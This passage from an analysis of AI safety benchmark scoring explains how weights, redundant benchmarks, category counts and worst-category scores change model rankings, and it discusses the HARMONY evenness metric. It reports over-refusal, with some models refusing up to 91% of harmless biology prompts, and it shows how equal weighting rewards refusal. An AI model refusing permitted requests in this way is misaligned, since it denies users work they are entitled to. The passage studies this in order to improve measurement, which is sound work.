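The opposite can happen too, because the reference rate is the higher of the two open models' rates, both overall and for each hazard. If one open model is weak on half the hazards and the other is weak on the rest, the reference rate will be higher for each hazard than it is overall. For example, if each open model has a rate of 3% on the hazards where it is weak and 1% on the others, the reference rate is 3% for every hazard but 2% overall. A model with a rate of 4% on every hazard would then be graded Good on each hazard but Fair overall.

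### How much the weights affect a ranking

Sha and Zhao tested how weights affect rankings on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six capability benchmarks. They drew 10,000 sets of random weights and ranked the 4,576 models with each set. The leader changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights were close to equal and in 63% when they were extreme. The model that leads under equal weights ranks only 441st in mathematics.

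Redundant benchmarks affect the overall score much as splitting a category does. Two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so an equally weighted average counts much the same ability twice. Removing MMLU-Pro left about 97% of model pairs in the same order, but the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

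Safety rankings also depend on how the categories are weighted. Deniz and colleagues ranked aiXamine's 15 best models using six sets of weights, each designed for a use such as healthcare or coding. Four different models came first, and switching from one set to another reversed the order of 27% of model pairs on average. GPT-4o was first for research and 14th for coding. The researchers chose these weights themselves, but they also tried 10,000 random sets. Eight models came first at least once, although one of the top four under equal weights came first in 82% of the draws. Across all the models tested, about 89% of pairs kept the order they had under equal weights. The weights therefore mainly affect the order of the strongest models, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing among.

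### The limit on what a composite can represent

Some categories conflict, so that models with better scores in one tend to have worse scores in the other. Sha and Zhao prove a limit on how well one number can represent both. Take two scores, s₁ and s₂, each scaled to have a variance of 1, with a correlation of r. Their equally weighted composite is s₁ + s₂. Its variance is 2 + 2r and its covariance with either score is 1 + r, so its correlation with each is:

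(1 + r) / √(2 + 2r) = √((1 + r)/2)

No other positive weights can raise both correlations above this value. Correlations work like the cosines of angles between arrows, and a composite with positive weights is an arrow somewhere between the arrows for the two scores. Turning it towards one score turns it away from the other, so the lower of the two correlations is highest when the composite is halfway between the scores.

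For two categories with a correlation of 0.9, the ceiling is 0.97 and the composite loses very little. Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones are very different. In the analysis of eight safety benchmarks by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, they had correlations of about −0.67 to −0.77:

√((1 − 0.67)/2) = 0.41

√((1 − 0.77)/2) = 0.34

Even the best composite of the two would account for only 12% to 17% of the variance in each. The conflict is weaker in aiXamine's results, where answering harmless requests correlates at −0.39 with resistance to jailbreaks and −0.22 with safety alignment. The ceiling on a composite's correlation with both of its measures is therefore 0.55 for the first pair and 0.62 for the second. aiXamine used other tests and models, so the ceiling depends on both.

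A low ceiling makes the composite a poor guide to either behaviour, though the composite can still be useful to someone who values the two equally.

Adding categories of one kind of request can make the composite reflect performance on that kind at the expense of the other. Suppose the correlation r between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is −0.7, and designers replace the single category of harmful requests with three that rank models identically. With equal weights, the composite's correlation with refusing harmful requests rises from 0.39 to 0.96. Its correlation with answering harmless requests falls from 0.39 to −0.46, so models with better overall scores would tend to refuse more harmless requests. Most safety taxonomies list many kinds of harm and few kinds of harmless request, if any, so equal weighting tends to reward refusal.

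### Why the worst category looks worse in a longer list

With a worst-category score, a model can't make up for failures on weapons with good results on harassment. But if a benchmark keeps its old categories and adds another, the worst result can only stay the same or get worse. Sometimes the new category reveals a real weakness, but often it only adds another chance of an unlucky result.

Consider a model whose true unsafe rate is exactly 5% in every category, so that it has no worst category. If its responses are independent, these are the results to expect:

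| Benchmark | Average unsafe rate in the worst category | Chance that some category exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 categories of 100 prompts | 8.6% | 11% |
| 100 categories of 100 prompts | 11.2% | 68% |
| 100 categories of 10 prompts | 28% | over 99% |
| 314 categories of 18 prompts | 24% | over 99% |

Suppose a buyer rejects every model with an unsafe rate above 10% in any category. The buyer would usually accept this model on the first benchmark but almost never on the last two. Small categories make the problem worse because their scores are less reliable. Two models' worst-category scores are therefore comparable only if both were tested on the same benchmark, and even then the worst category needs retesting with new prompts.

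The gap between a model's best and worst categories has the same defect. Deniz and colleagues measured how much models' scores varied across aiXamine's 215 categories. They calculated the standard deviation and the best-to-worst gap within each test, and then averaged them by service:

| Service | Average standard deviation (points) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | 17.8 | 47.0 |
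| Privacy | 16.1 | 23.9 |
| Answering harmless requests | 12.4 | 41.1 |
| Safety alignment | 5.6 | 16.8 |

Category scores vary more in privacy than in answering harmless requests, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is much smaller. A likely reason is that privacy tests with categories average about five each, while the tests of harmless requests have ten, and more categories give more chances for a very high or very low score. The standard deviation is a fairer comparison than the gap, though it still includes noise from small categories.

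### One number or a profile

A single overall score is easy to use. Ghosh and colleagues included an overall grade in AILuminate so that people without technical training could answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a system. A regulator can base a rule on a grade, and a buyer can compare 20 models without reading 240 hazard results. The overall score is also more reliable than the score of any small category. Buyers who had only the category scores would have to combine them in their heads, using weights that nobody could check.

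Models with similar headline results can behave very differently. In appliedscientific's *RefusalBench*, which tests how models respond to questions about biological research, nine models refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. In aiXamine, GPT-5 mini scores 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o overall but 21.7 points lower on privacy, which would matter to a hospital considering a switch.

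Even a category score can average over large differences between subcategories. In AIR-Bench, Claude 3 Sonnet refused 70% of the prompts about automated decisions, but its refusal rates in the subcategories ranged from under 20% to over 90%.

One proposed compromise is to publish a second number showing how evenly a model performs. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, call theirs HARMONY. For each subdomain i, it combines the share of items, wᵢ, with the distance between the model's score there, aᵢ, and its overall average, μ:

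pᵢ is proportional to wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

The constant b sets how quickly a subdomain's weight shrinks as its score moves away from the average. It depends on how far the scores typically are from their median, with a minimum of 0.02. After scaling the p values to add up to 1, the formula measures how evenly they are spread over the k subdomains:

HARMONY = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

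HARMONY is 1 when the subdomains are equally large and the model does equally well in all of them, and close to 0 when nearly all the weight falls on one subdomain. Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated it for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, most of which test capabilities. They grouped questions by how similarly each model responded to them, rather than by the benchmarks' own categories, and then removed questions that were too much alike. Average accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as BoolQ, but often shifted significantly on those with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions. They recommend reporting HARMONY alongside accuracy so that readers can see when an average depends heavily on the mix of questions.

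HARMONY has a serious weakness for safety because it measures whether most categories resemble one another, so one terrible category barely affects it, and the effect shrinks as the list grows. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 10% of prompts in nine equal categories and 60% in the tenth. The tenth category's p value is practically zero and the other nine are equal, so HARMONY is log 9/log 10, or 0.95. With 99 categories at 10% and one at 60%, it is 0.998. HARMONY also depends on how prompts are labeled. If a model does equally well everywhere, splitting one of ten equal categories into five lowers its HARMONY from 1 to 0.93. Uzunoğlu and colleagues caution that a high value doesn't rule out narrow coverage.

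Most buyers would probably be best served by a composite score with published weights, plus separate limits for a few severe categories that have enough prompts to support them. Results on harmless requests should stay outside the composite so they don't offset results on harmful ones. Publishing all the category scores would let a hospital or a software company apply its own weights.

### What to publish beside the category count

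A category count means little unless readers know which level of the taxonomy it refers to and how many separate requests each category contains. For example, AIR-Bench's 314 categories are the narrowest of four levels and have about six base prompts each. It also helps to give the size of the smallest category, because an average can hide categories with almost no prompts.

Benchmark developers should also publish the formula for the overall score and the weight that each broad topic receives. They could then show whether the order of the leading models changes under other reasonable weights, as Deniz and colleagues did. If they report a worst category, readers need to know how many prompts it had, the margin of error for its score and how many categories were compared.

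When a new version of a benchmark adds categories, its overall scores are no longer comparable with the old ones. Developers can fix this by also publishing each model's score on the original categories, with the original weights. If a model's unsafe rate rises from 12% to 17% between versions, readers can then see whether the model became less safe or the rate rose only because the benchmark split its privacy category into five.
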